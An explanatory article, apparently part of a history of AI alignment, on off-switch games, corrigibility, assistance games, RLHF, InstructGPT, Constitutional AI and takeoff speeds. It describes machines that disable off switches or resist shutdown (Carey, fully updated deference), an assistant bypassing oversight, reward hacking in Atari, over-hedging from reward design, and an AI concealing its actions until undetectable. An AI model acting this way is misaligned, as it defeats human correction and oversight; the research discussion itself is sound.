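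Suppose, with invented numbers, that the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Only the person knows which. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits and the person always decides correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does best by waiting and leaving the switch alone.

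Waiting is valuable only because the person's decision carries information. If the person pressed the switch at random, waiting would be worth between 0 and 2, and the robot would do at least as well by acting. In its shutdown research, MIRI had started from a known utility function and tried to make the agent indifferent to the button. In the off-switch game, however, the robot has a reason to keep the button working, because it learns from a press that the action would have been a mistake.

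People also make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, the robot loses some good actions and carries out some bad ones. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e, which simplifies to 6 − 10e. This is more than the 2 from acting without waiting only if e is below 0.4, and that threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident that its action is good.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
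|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general result for a perfectly rational person. The robot never does worse by waiting, and it does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. For people who make mistakes, they assumed that errors are less likely when more is at stake, and that the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is then

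Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The advantage of deferring grows with the robot's uncertainty about whether the action is good or bad, and with the person's sensitivity to what is good for them. Sometimes people would want this advantage to be smaller. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not let the toddler switch it off.

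Designers could make the robot defer more readily by increasing its uncertainty, but too much uncertainty would make it less useful. In further calculations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and the loss from excess uncertainty was larger when it had more actions to choose from. This is a serious practical difficulty, because commercial developers have a reason to build systems that act without asking.

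### When the machine's model is wrong

The theorem assumes that the robot starts with reasonable beliefs. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examined what happens if programmers make a mistake in the reward function. MIRI supported the research.

In his example, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The two values of θ are equally likely. The programmers write the reward function correctly 90% of the time, but otherwise reverse a sign, so that the machine values the risky action at 2 or +54. Both figures are higher than 1, so the faulty machine takes the risky action whatever it learns about θ. There is a 5% chance that the machine is faulty and θ is 1, which lowers the person's expected reward by 2.5. The other cases can add at most 1.9, so the expected reward is negative even with the best possible instructions.

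An off switch does not help if the machine decides whether to obey it. The machine treats a shutdown order as evidence about θ, and under the faulty function no value of θ makes shutting down worthwhile. This is the extreme case of the table above, in which the machine is completely confident and no human judge is reliable enough to be worth consulting.

Carey compared this with a machine that has to obey a shutdown order. The person can then ask for the safe action and shut the machine down if it takes the risky path, which is worth 0.9 on average. The protection disappears if the machine can reach its goal without passing the point where the button works. Carey also tried utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong had described in 2010, and gave the machine as much reward for shutting down as it expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the button even slightly reduces the machine's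 reward, but the machine will avoid the button if doing so brings a trivial benefit, such as being able to reuse the button's hardware.

Other safeguards compare the machine's predictions with what actually happens. In a Berkeley proposal from the same year, the machine obeys orders for a while to check whether it can predict them, and defers permanently if it cannot. Carey described a machine that cannot tell two actions apart and always performs the worse one. The person repeatedly chooses what the machine treats as a single action, so the machine predicts the choice perfectly and passes the check. If the better action is shutting down, the machine ignores the off switch from then on.

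Carey chose an error that leaves the machine with no useful uncertainty. A less severe error might leave it uncertain enough to stop when told. He argued that an off switch exists for the errors nobody foresaw, so it should work even if the rest of the system contains such errors. He recommended a small shutdown module that engineers could verify separately, and thought such a system could be described within the assistance-game framework. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, summarizes his result more mildly: a machine may still resist correction if its uncertainty about the reward is not appropriately specified.

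### The problem of fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection applies even if the robot is programmed correctly. In the off-switch game, the robot can learn whether the action is good only from the person's decision. In the example with a 60% chance of success, waiting is worth 5.5 if the person errs 5% of the time. Suppose the robot could instead disable the switch, study the person until it knew the answer, and then decide for itself, reducing the payoff by a total of 0.2. This is worth 5.8, more than waiting, so the robot disables the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this possibility at the end of their paper.

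If the robot reaches the right answer, the person loses very little. *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out the objection, which concerns a machine that learns everything it can and still has the wrong goal. The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a machine that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips but unsure which colour they prefer. It has a reason to ask about the colour, but once it knows the answer is red, it has no further reason to listen and makes red paperclips. A machine that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown from the start, because being switched off would prevent it from learning the colour and making the paperclips.

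It is hard to remove this incentive without also removing the reason to defer. The machine defers because it can learn about the goal from people's behaviour, but then it can usually learn the goal by watching them. If it can't learn anything from their behaviour, it gains nothing by deferring. If it can never resolve some of its uncertainty, it acts on an average of the remaining possible goals, as it would with a fixed objective. *Problem of fully updated deference* suggests one direction for research, a machine that expects its own conclusions about the goal to be wrong however much evidence it considers, but offers no design for one.

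Russell replied in comments that Astral Codex Ten published along with Yudkowsky's answers. He thought the objection misunderstood the proposal. He said a machine could become certain about paperclips only if its designers initially gave every other goal a probability of zero, which they should never do. With a broader range of possibilities, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops gathering evidence when more is no longer worth gathering, which can happen while it is still uncertain. He expected that, under any learning rule people currently know how to write, the average of the remaining possibilities would be far from what people value.

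They also disagreed about whether continued observation is a problem. Russell asked what harm there could be in a machine that keeps watching, if watching is guaranteed to be harmless. If the machine uses scarce resources or blocks a railway line while it watches, the person might object, which gives the machine a reason to ask first. This reply works for a machine whose model of people is roughly right, but not for one that, like Carey's, expects the person to object and has already discounted the objection.

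Russell also argued that replacing a list of human values with a method for learning them is real progress, just as someone who can't find the square root of a huge number in their head can still write a program that finds it. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct learning rule is probably much simpler than human values. But he thought that a machine with a correct rule would never need correction, while one with an almost correct rule would need correction and refuse it.

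According to Astral Codex Ten, the central question is whether a machine could end up with a model of human preferences that is wrong and can no longer be corrected. The off-switch theorem cannot settle this, because it assumes that the machine starts with the right probabilities. Russell also argued that people would do well even if the machine's final goal were slightly wrong, since 99.9% of the achievable value is probably far more than they could obtain unaided. But his argument measures the error by its consequences, and Yudkowsky worries that a small error in the rule could have enormous consequences. In Carey's example, a tiny error in the code, a reversed sign, turns a loss of 50 into an apparent gain of 54.

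Both sides accept that the machine's incentive to defer disappears as it learns. Russell said that a machine certain of what the person will decide gains nothing by waiting. Assistance games therefore offer the most protection while the machine still has a lot to learn and its uncertainty allows for mistakes its designers may have made.

### Several people and hidden information

The original games have one person, who can see everything that matters to the decision. Later work at Berkeley relaxed both assumptions.

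When a machine serves several people, it has to decide whose preferences count and by how much, and those people have a reason to mislead it. Suppose Ann values a warm office at 6 and Ben values a cool one at 10. A machine that maximises their combined reward will choose the cool office. If Ann convinced it that warmth was worth more than 10 to her, it would choose the warm office and she would gain 6. In a game with one person, that person has no such reason to mislead the machine, because its goal is to maximise that person's reward.

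Arnaud Fickinger, Russell and others studied such games in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020). They pointed out that impossibility theorems about voting apply, so no rule for combining preferences avoids every kind of manipulation. Their game reduces the temptation to exaggerate by having people first make choices that affect their own rewards. If Ann had to give up 7 to make her exaggeration convincing, it would not be worth it. This helps only when pretending means giving up a lot of one's own reward, and it leaves open whether adding up people's rewards is fair.

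Hidden information can weaken deference even when there is only one person, who never makes a mistake. In a hypothetical case, an assistant wants to install a program on a user's computer. The assistant knows which of two programs it has, and the user knows whether the computer is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Program A | −2 | +10 |
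| Program B | +10 | −10 |

The assistant can install the program without asking, do nothing, or wait for the user to say yes or no. If it always waits, the user has to decide without knowing which program it is, and the average result is 2. A better plan is to install A without asking and wait only with B. The user can then infer from the request that the program is B, so the user accepts it on an old computer and refuses it on a new one. This plan averages 4.5, the highest possible result, although the assistant installs A even when the user has an old computer and would have refused it.

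Andrew Garber, Russell and others showed in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) that the best strategy can bypass the off switch in this way even when the person is perfectly rational. The obvious remedy in the example is to let the assistant name the program, which would make asking every time worth 5. But if the plan is complicated, the person may be unable to absorb everything the machine knows, and choosing what to tell them gives the machine a good deal of influence over their decision.

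### Can anyone solve these games?

An assistance game is useful in practice only if a computer can find a good strategy for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2016 that the two-player game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem with a single decision-maker in which part of the situation is hidden. Here the decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator who chooses instructions for both players. The robot needs to remember only the current state and its beliefs about θ.

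This was simpler than the general problem of two players with different information, but still very hard. At each step the coordinator has to specify what the person would do for every possible goal. With five human actions and ten goals, there are 5¹⁰ (nearly ten million) possible instructions, not counting the robot's own actions. In 2018 Dhruv Malik and colleagues removed this exponential growth by working out the person's best action separately for each goal. Their method also allowed for a person who is not perfectly rational. It made larger games solvable, but the robot still has to plan over every belief it might come to hold, which is too slow for most live interactions.

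Two papers from July 2026 approached the difficulty in different ways. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly and have to develop a common language as they go. In each round the person has a preference and acts, and the assistant sees the action and responds. Even with only ten preferences and ten actions each, there are 10²⁰ possible pairs of strategies.

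Their algorithms run in reasonable time and guarantee that the average reward eventually reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The researchers also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false. The total shortfall from the 63% mark grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. If the players start with a shared code for interpreting the person's actions, it grows only as the square root of T. Ignoring constants, the total shortfall after 10,000 rounds would be 100 with a shared code and 1,000 without one.

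These are the first such guarantees for repeated assistance games, but they depend on strong assumptions. The person has to follow a prescribed algorithm, though the assistant can use many standard ones. The assistant must learn the true reward after every round, which nobody can reliably provide in many alignment problems. The sequence of preferences must also be fixed in advance, so the result does not cover an assistant that changes what people want. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that learning faces fundamental limits when preferences can depend on earlier rounds.

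Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, looked for games that are easy to solve exactly. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. One target shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the first shape, but the robot gives it only a 20% probability.

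A conventional robot assumes that the person acts as if working alone. On that assumption, someone who wants the first shape always starts with a block at the side, and someone who wants the second does so half the time. Seeing a block at the side therefore raises the robot's estimate of the probability that the person wants the first shape from 20% to 33%. The second shape is still more likely, so the robot puts its own block on top. If the person starts with a block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that they want the second shape, so the person cannot get the first shape with either move.

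The robot that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose reasons one step further. A person who wanted the second shape could have made that clear by putting a block on top. The person did not, so the robot concludes that they must want the first. It puts its block at the side and completes the right shape. This reasoning gives an exact solution whenever each goal has its own signal and signalling does not reduce the person's reward. The office-supplies game does not meet the second condition, because teaching the robot reduced the person's reward by 0.02.

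The proof assumes an almost perfectly rational person, and the demonstration is a calculation for this toy example. Other researchers have worried that a robot that treats people's actions as lessons will go wrong when people are not trying to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot at least responds to more of what people do, which gives them more control. They call the result corrigible, meaning that the person can always steer the robot to the right goal, but they did not model a robot that might disable its off switch.

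### A building assistant in Minecraft

Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, used a simplified version of the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. Both can place and break blocks, and they share a score, gaining a point for each correct change and losing one for each wrong change.

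PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed at this. Early in training, almost every block the assistant placed was wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks made it slightly more active, but Laidlaw and colleagues warned that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building so it could do the work itself.

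Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search program, adapted from the one that mastered chess and Go, uses these predictions to compare possible moves. With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best PPO assistant.

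The assistant also needs a realistic model of people to train with. Models trained to build as well as possible were far too fast, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Models that only imitated recordings of five people were too slow, because their small mistakes accumulated. The best model combined imitation with planning and finished 26% in the same time.

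Laidlaw and colleagues then compared their assistant with two others. One predicted what the person would do next, much as a code-completion tool does, and the other also learned to imitate an expert human helper. The simulated person built test houses that none of the assistants had seen in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Building actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
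|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. For example, when it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest.

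This is good evidence that an assistance game with an enormous number of goals is solvable, and that the solution helps real people. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their assistant with one trained by a full version of RLHF, the usual way to train assistants on human preferences, because people can hardly judge one small move in isolation. The experiment also measured only help with building. An assistant that accepts a correction to a wall may not accept being shut down, and a Minecraft assistant has no opportunity to deceive anyone about anything important.

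Laidlaw and colleagues only sketched how to apply the method to language models. Messages would be the players' actions, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions and would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user. For programming, the hidden goal could be a set of tests that the finished code must pass, so the assistant would gain by fixing bugs the user had not noticed.

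In Minecraft, a block is correct if it matches the blueprint. A language model judging an ordinary task has no blueprint, so it will sometimes reward the wrong thing, and training would teach the assistant to exploit those mistakes. The simulated user might also differ from real people in unnoticed ways, so the assistant would misinterpret what real people say.

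## Did learning from human feedback serve alignment or speed up AI?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has had the most practical success of the methods the newer schools worked on, because companies adopted it to turn language models into assistants. The modern version comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint OpenAI and DeepMind project whose six authors also included Amodei. They noted that RLHF could count as an assistance game in which the person can only state preferences. Christiano saw RLHF as a first step towards supervising tasks that people cannot judge. Critics within the alignment field think it mainly made AI products usable sooner.

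### How comparisons become a reward

Someone who can't write a formula for a good backflip can usually say which of two attempts is better. RLHF therefore begins by showing people pairs of outputs and recording their choices.

A second neural network, the reward model, then learns to give each output a score that predicts those choices. If two outputs have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

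P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

With scores of 2 and 1, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so 12 and 11 give the same answer. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

During training, the reward model's error on each comparison is the negative natural log of the probability it gave to the person's choice. In the example, the error is 0.31 if the person picks the first output and 1.31 if they pick the second, so a surprising choice changes the scores more. Christiano and his co-authors also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they sometimes make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. This lowers the predicted chance that the person picks the first output from 73% to 71%.

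In the last step, reinforcement learning trains the main model to produce outputs with high scores. The scores are only estimates, and a model trained too hard on them will find outputs that the reward model scores too highly. With language models, researchers usually subtract a penalty of β ln(p/p₀) from the score, where p is the model's current probability of giving an answer, p₀ is its probability before this step, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses 0.23 points.

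Some later methods leave out the separate reward model. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes several of them, including Direct Preference Optimization, which uses the same comparison formula to adjust the language model directly.

### Backflips and video games

The 2017 experiments used simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and took three to five seconds to choose between them. The learning program had no access to the task's true score.

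| Task | Comparisons by people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight standard robotics tasks | 700 per task | Usually close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most, but often below training on the true score |
| Repeated backflips by a hopping robot | 900 | Consistent, landing upright each time |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
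| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Mostly successful, but confused by changes of background |

Nobody had a reward function for the last three tasks, so they best illustrate what the method was for. People's feedback sometimes worked better than the official score. In the normal version of Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, which helped the program learn to overtake, a skill it rarely discovered by chance. In Q*bert, however, the program never got past the first level, possibly because the short clips were confusing.

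The feedback also had to continue during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all of it at the start, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong without trying to score, so rallies went on indefinitely, because the reward model had learned only part of the goal. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added human demonstrations to the comparisons. In seven of nine games, the resulting program beat one that only imitated people, but the paper also reported reward hacking.

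The method was cheap. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing for an Atari game cost about $25. Researchers had learned rewards from human ratings since at least 2009, but in much simpler settings. The contribution was to make this work with deep learning.

### From summaries to InstructGPT

Christiano next wanted to apply learning from human feedback to language models. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford, who would later create OpenAI's first GPT model, built a prototype with an older kind of network, but it did not look promising enough to expand. Irving, who had joined OpenAI that year, started a larger team in 2018. Its first language-model project, finished in 2019, trained models to continue text in a particular style and to summarise articles. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and the team improved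 the summarising until it seemed ready for commercial use.

OpenAI then applied the method to its customers' requests. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and ranked model-generated ones. The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate the contractors' answers, then used the rankings for RLHF. They called the result InstructGPT.

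People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. They preferred it 73% of the time to a version trained only on the written answers, a gap of about one point in the formula above. The extra training took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

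InstructGPT was also more truthful. When a task required it to use only the information supplied, it invented facts in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but more when asked to be toxic, because it was better at following instructions. Tests of social bias showed no improvement.

Some of InstructGPT's faults came from the feedback. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that they had caused this by telling the contractors to reward humility, which taught the reward model to favour hedging. The contractors also agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. They were mostly English speakers in the United States and South-East Asia, and they followed the researchers' instructions, so InstructGPT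 learned the preferences of a particular group of people.

### Sparrow and Constitutional AI

At DeepMind, Irving helped start the company's first large language model, Gopher, in 2020, then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) quotes DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy, but concluded that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot".

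Amodei and other former OpenAI employees had meanwhile founded Anthropic. Its first paper, in 2021, proposed an assistant that would be helpful, honest and harmless. In 2022 Anthropic used RLHF to train a helpful and harmless assistant, with people comparing answers separately for each quality. The two qualities can conflict, since refusing a request for dangerous instructions is harmless but unhelpful.

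Later that year, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which replaces people's judgments of harmlessness with a model's. Developers write a list of principles, called the constitution. The model answers a request, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. For example, if a user asks how to get through a neighbour's locked door, the model's first draft might explain how to pick the lock. The model would then note that this could help a burglar, and rewrite the answer to decline and suggest phoning the neighbour. Developers then train the model on many such rewritten answers.

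In a second stage, a model uses the principles to compare pairs of answers, and its choices train the reward model. The rest works like RLHF. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. People still provided the comparisons for helpfulness.

Constitutional AI reduces the human labour needed for feedback, and anyone can read its principles. But if the judging model misapplies a principle, the model in training can learn the same mistake, and people see few of the comparisons. Amplification and debate were supposed to give people a way to check answers they could not otherwise judge, and Constitutional AI does not do this.

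### Why alignment researchers built it

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explains that he wanted to work on the ways training on human judgments would fail. People might be unable to tell whether an action is good, or a system might behave well until it was too powerful to correct. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought human feedback was too expensive to train on, so they had no interest in how such training might fail. He thought he had to show that the basic method worked before anyone would help him fix its problems.

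He also needed to get RLHF working in practice. Debate and recursive reward modelling both learn a reward from an expensive judge, so a team that couldn't make RLHF work had little chance with either. He planned to have a prototype of amplification with language models around the end of 2018, but later said the schedule was about two and a half times too optimistic.

This explanation comes from 2023, but earlier papers support it. The papers on debate and amplification came out only a year after the first RLHF paper. Months before ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues described RLHF as a building block for several proposals to align superhuman systems.

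The InstructGPT paper also contains evidence for the critics. It concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. The researchers presented this as good news for alignment, since companies would have a reason to adopt it, but the finding also means alignment work had become one of the cheapest ways to improve a product.

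### How much faster did AI progress?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by one estimate it had 100 million monthly users within about two months. Around that time, Christiano argued that RLHF had not been very important commercially. He thought that training on good examples worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it was worth money to them.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to its conversational design, easy access and the public's ignorance of how good language models had become. The two men then roughly estimated the effect on when powerful AI would arrive.

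| Cause | Who estimated it | Time by which powerful AI came closer |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work on RLHF and language models, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks |
| ChatGPT's effect on investment and competition | Habryka | 8 to 16 weeks |

Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which by his figures would be at least 4 to 8 weeks. These are guesses, but they narrow the disagreement, since even the higher figure is a matter of months. Habryka was more worried that Google and Microsoft would now race each other and make AI harder to regulate, which an estimate in weeks does not measure.

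They also disagreed about how well ChatGPT would have worked without RLHF. Christiano pointed to two OpenAI models from 2022. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs reviewers rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with a reward model. Comparisons he had seen suggested a real but modest difference. But both models learned from human ratings, and OpenAI may have used different data for each, so these comparisons cannot show what would have happened without human feedback.

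Habryka's example was Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. He thought its aggressive behaviour in early 2023 made it commercially unviable, and he took this as a sign of what happens without RLHF. But it was only another writer's guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF, and some commenters thought Microsoft had just trained Sydney badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, for instance, which other models trained without RLHF did not do. One commenter suggested that RLHF matters less for producing good answers than for avoiding terrible ones. If so, the average quality of answers would be a poor guide to RLHF's commercial value, since one terrible answer can embarrass a large company.

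Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, cites the result for the 1.3-billion-parameter model against Christiano. He says the larger model in that comparison had learned from written examples, but it was the original GPT-3, so the result combines the effects of the examples and RLHF. The 73% preference at equal size is better evidence for his point and makes Christiano's "nearly as well" look too strong. According to Ngo, Beth Barnes objects that the InstructGPT results probably reflect training towards the contractors' own tastes. Ouyang and colleagues partly answer this with their finding that contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

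### Did alignment and capability research become the same thing?

In his retrospective, Ngo argues that people at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic who wanted to make AI safe first helped build larger language models and then added RLHF to make them useful. Theoretical work on amplification had stressed the safety of imitation, but the papers on language models used RLHF because it performed better. He sees little difference between this work and what a far-sighted person would have done just to make AI more capable.

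Ngo gives several examples. Amodei justified larger models at OpenAI partly by arguing that safety researchers needed a model that could hold a real conversation about human values. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed this strategy internally and Irving supported it. John Schulman, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems", later led work on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Schulman described it as an alignment project because a model that can look things up should be more honest. Several safety researchers joined, and much of WebGPT's code and training went into ChatGPT. Ngo thinks Anthropic's use of "helpful" merged alignment with capability, and its use of "harmless" merged alignment with enforcing political views.

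Christiano had argued that holding back RLHF would create an overhang, a stock of easy improvements that nobody has yet made. People would underestimate AI, and progress would be faster and more abrupt when they found out. Ngo replies that progress made earlier usually leaves more time to build on it. Safety researchers have also used the overhang argument for one part of AI development after another, each time assuming that something else would limit progress later. That assumption fails if they speed up every part.

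Ngo says he is not confident that accelerating AI was bad for the world, but he is confident that a community which repeatedly produces the opposite of its stated goal should not be trusted with great power. He blames ambition, fear of criticising powerful people, and arguments about consequences loose enough to justify almost anything, and he includes himself in the criticism. His claims about private motives rest largely on his own memory and interpretation. Irving wrote after leaving industry that safety work in AI companies both improves safety and speeds up progress. He thought the case for such work was often correct, but found it "uneasy to live in day to day".

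A simpler explanation is that capability gains were easier to get than alignment gains, especially while models were weak. A group that sincerely worked on both would then have made more progress on capabilities. This would not excuse every decision Ngo describes, but it would make the bad results weaker evidence of bad reasoning, since no other approach may have led to a much better balance between the two.

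The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, who has an obvious stake in the question, argued in a comment on Ngo's essay that many of the most visible faults of AI products are alignment faults, so fixing them inevitably makes the products more valuable. He also thought Ngo had ignored the benefits, since current systems could do considerable damage but mostly don't, and they write out much of their reasoning in words that people can monitor. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of them to luck. He did not think anyone could reliably work out what would have happened otherwise.

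### What each side needs to be true

Christiano's argument requires both that RLHF, or something almost as good, was likely to arrive soon after chatbots became profitable, and that the early start helped safety research. One commenter objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the work made no difference in either direction. Christiano answered that most scientific work mainly makes things happen sooner. His position is consistent if the extra years helped researchers while companies still had little use for the method.

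Habryka's argument holds only if ordinary training on examples was a poor substitute for RLHF and other teams were well behind. He argued that before ChatGPT, no lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which had many of the same people. Sparrow is a counterexample, since DeepMind published it two months before ChatGPT's release. But Irving had led the OpenAI team before he led Sparrow, so Sparrow wasn't independent enough to prove Christiano right. Christiano also argued that Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have held back if Christiano had warned him that RLHF would speed up commercial AI.

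The best evidence that others would have developed RLHF for chatbots is in the papers' own reference lists. By 2020, several groups outside this circle had used human feedback as a reward for translation, dialogue and story writing, though none had trained a general assistant on anything like GPT-3's scale. Someone else would very likely have developed the technique for chatbots eventually, but the record cannot show whether that would have taken six months or three years, and the size of the acceleration depends on that.

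There is more evidence about whether safety researchers used the time. OpenAI's team did go on to its 2021 work on summarizing books. Ngo says that, to a first approximation, the next step after RLHF never came. That was nearly true for several years, although DeepMind's debate training in 2026 was clearly such a step. Christiano accepts a version of the criticism. He had expected debate and methods for splitting up tasks to start working with models far smaller than GPT-3, and was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. He considers this the best argument that his work had little impact, because researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent those years on methods that worked with small models.

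## Where did the new schools disagree with MIRI and with each other?

In defending RLHF, Christiano assumed that researchers would have time to study weak systems and correct their faults before dangerous systems arrived. Yudkowsky doubted they would have that time. How suddenly advanced AI would arrive was one of five questions on which the schools disagreed, apart from their differences in method.

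The table gives each school's usual answers, though members of the same school often disagreed. Only Christiano and MIRI's researchers argued with each other at length, so their positions are much better documented than those of the other two schools.

| Question | MIRI | "Concrete Problems" | Amplification and debate | Assistance games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How suddenly will advanced AI arrive? | Probably suddenly, with little effect on the economy beforehand | No position | Over several years, with large effects along the way | No common position, but two members expected gradual progress |
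| Will it resemble current machine learning? | Doubtful, though half its planned work from 2016 was for that case | Assumes so for now | Quite possibly, so alignment has to work for it | Opinions vary, and the theory does not require it |
| Must theory come before practice? | Yes | No, experiments come first | The two go together | Redefine the objective first, then build and test |
| What should the machine be aligned to? | Human values eventually, but a limited task first | The designer's objective, even an informal one | What its operator wants it to do | People's preferences |
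| How likely is a catastrophe? | Very likely | No estimate | About 10% of the future's expected value lost | About 10%, according to one member |

### How suddenly will advanced AI arrive?

"Takeoff" is researchers' term for the change from AI with little influence on the world to AI with overwhelming influence. According to AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, instead called a takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% when he wrote.

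*A slow takeoff might still look fast* explains how a takeoff could pass this test and still feel abrupt. Suppose AI can replace people in any kind of work, human output stays at 100, and AI output triples every year.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
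| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling. Output then doubles again in the fifth year. This counts as a slow takeoff, even though AI was adding only 7% to growth three years before the end. In Bostrom's terms, it would be a moderate one.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff because developers can usually build a slightly worse version of a technology first. He argued that before anyone could raise the money to build an AI able to take over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier, built an AI that would transform the world without taking it over, and made enormous profits.

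When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this argument, Yudkowsky objected that an AI with 95% of the necessary technology might have less than 10% of the effect. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but they can't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also argued that some abilities matter only when they are complete. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would still expect to get caught, so it would behave well until it could hide everything.

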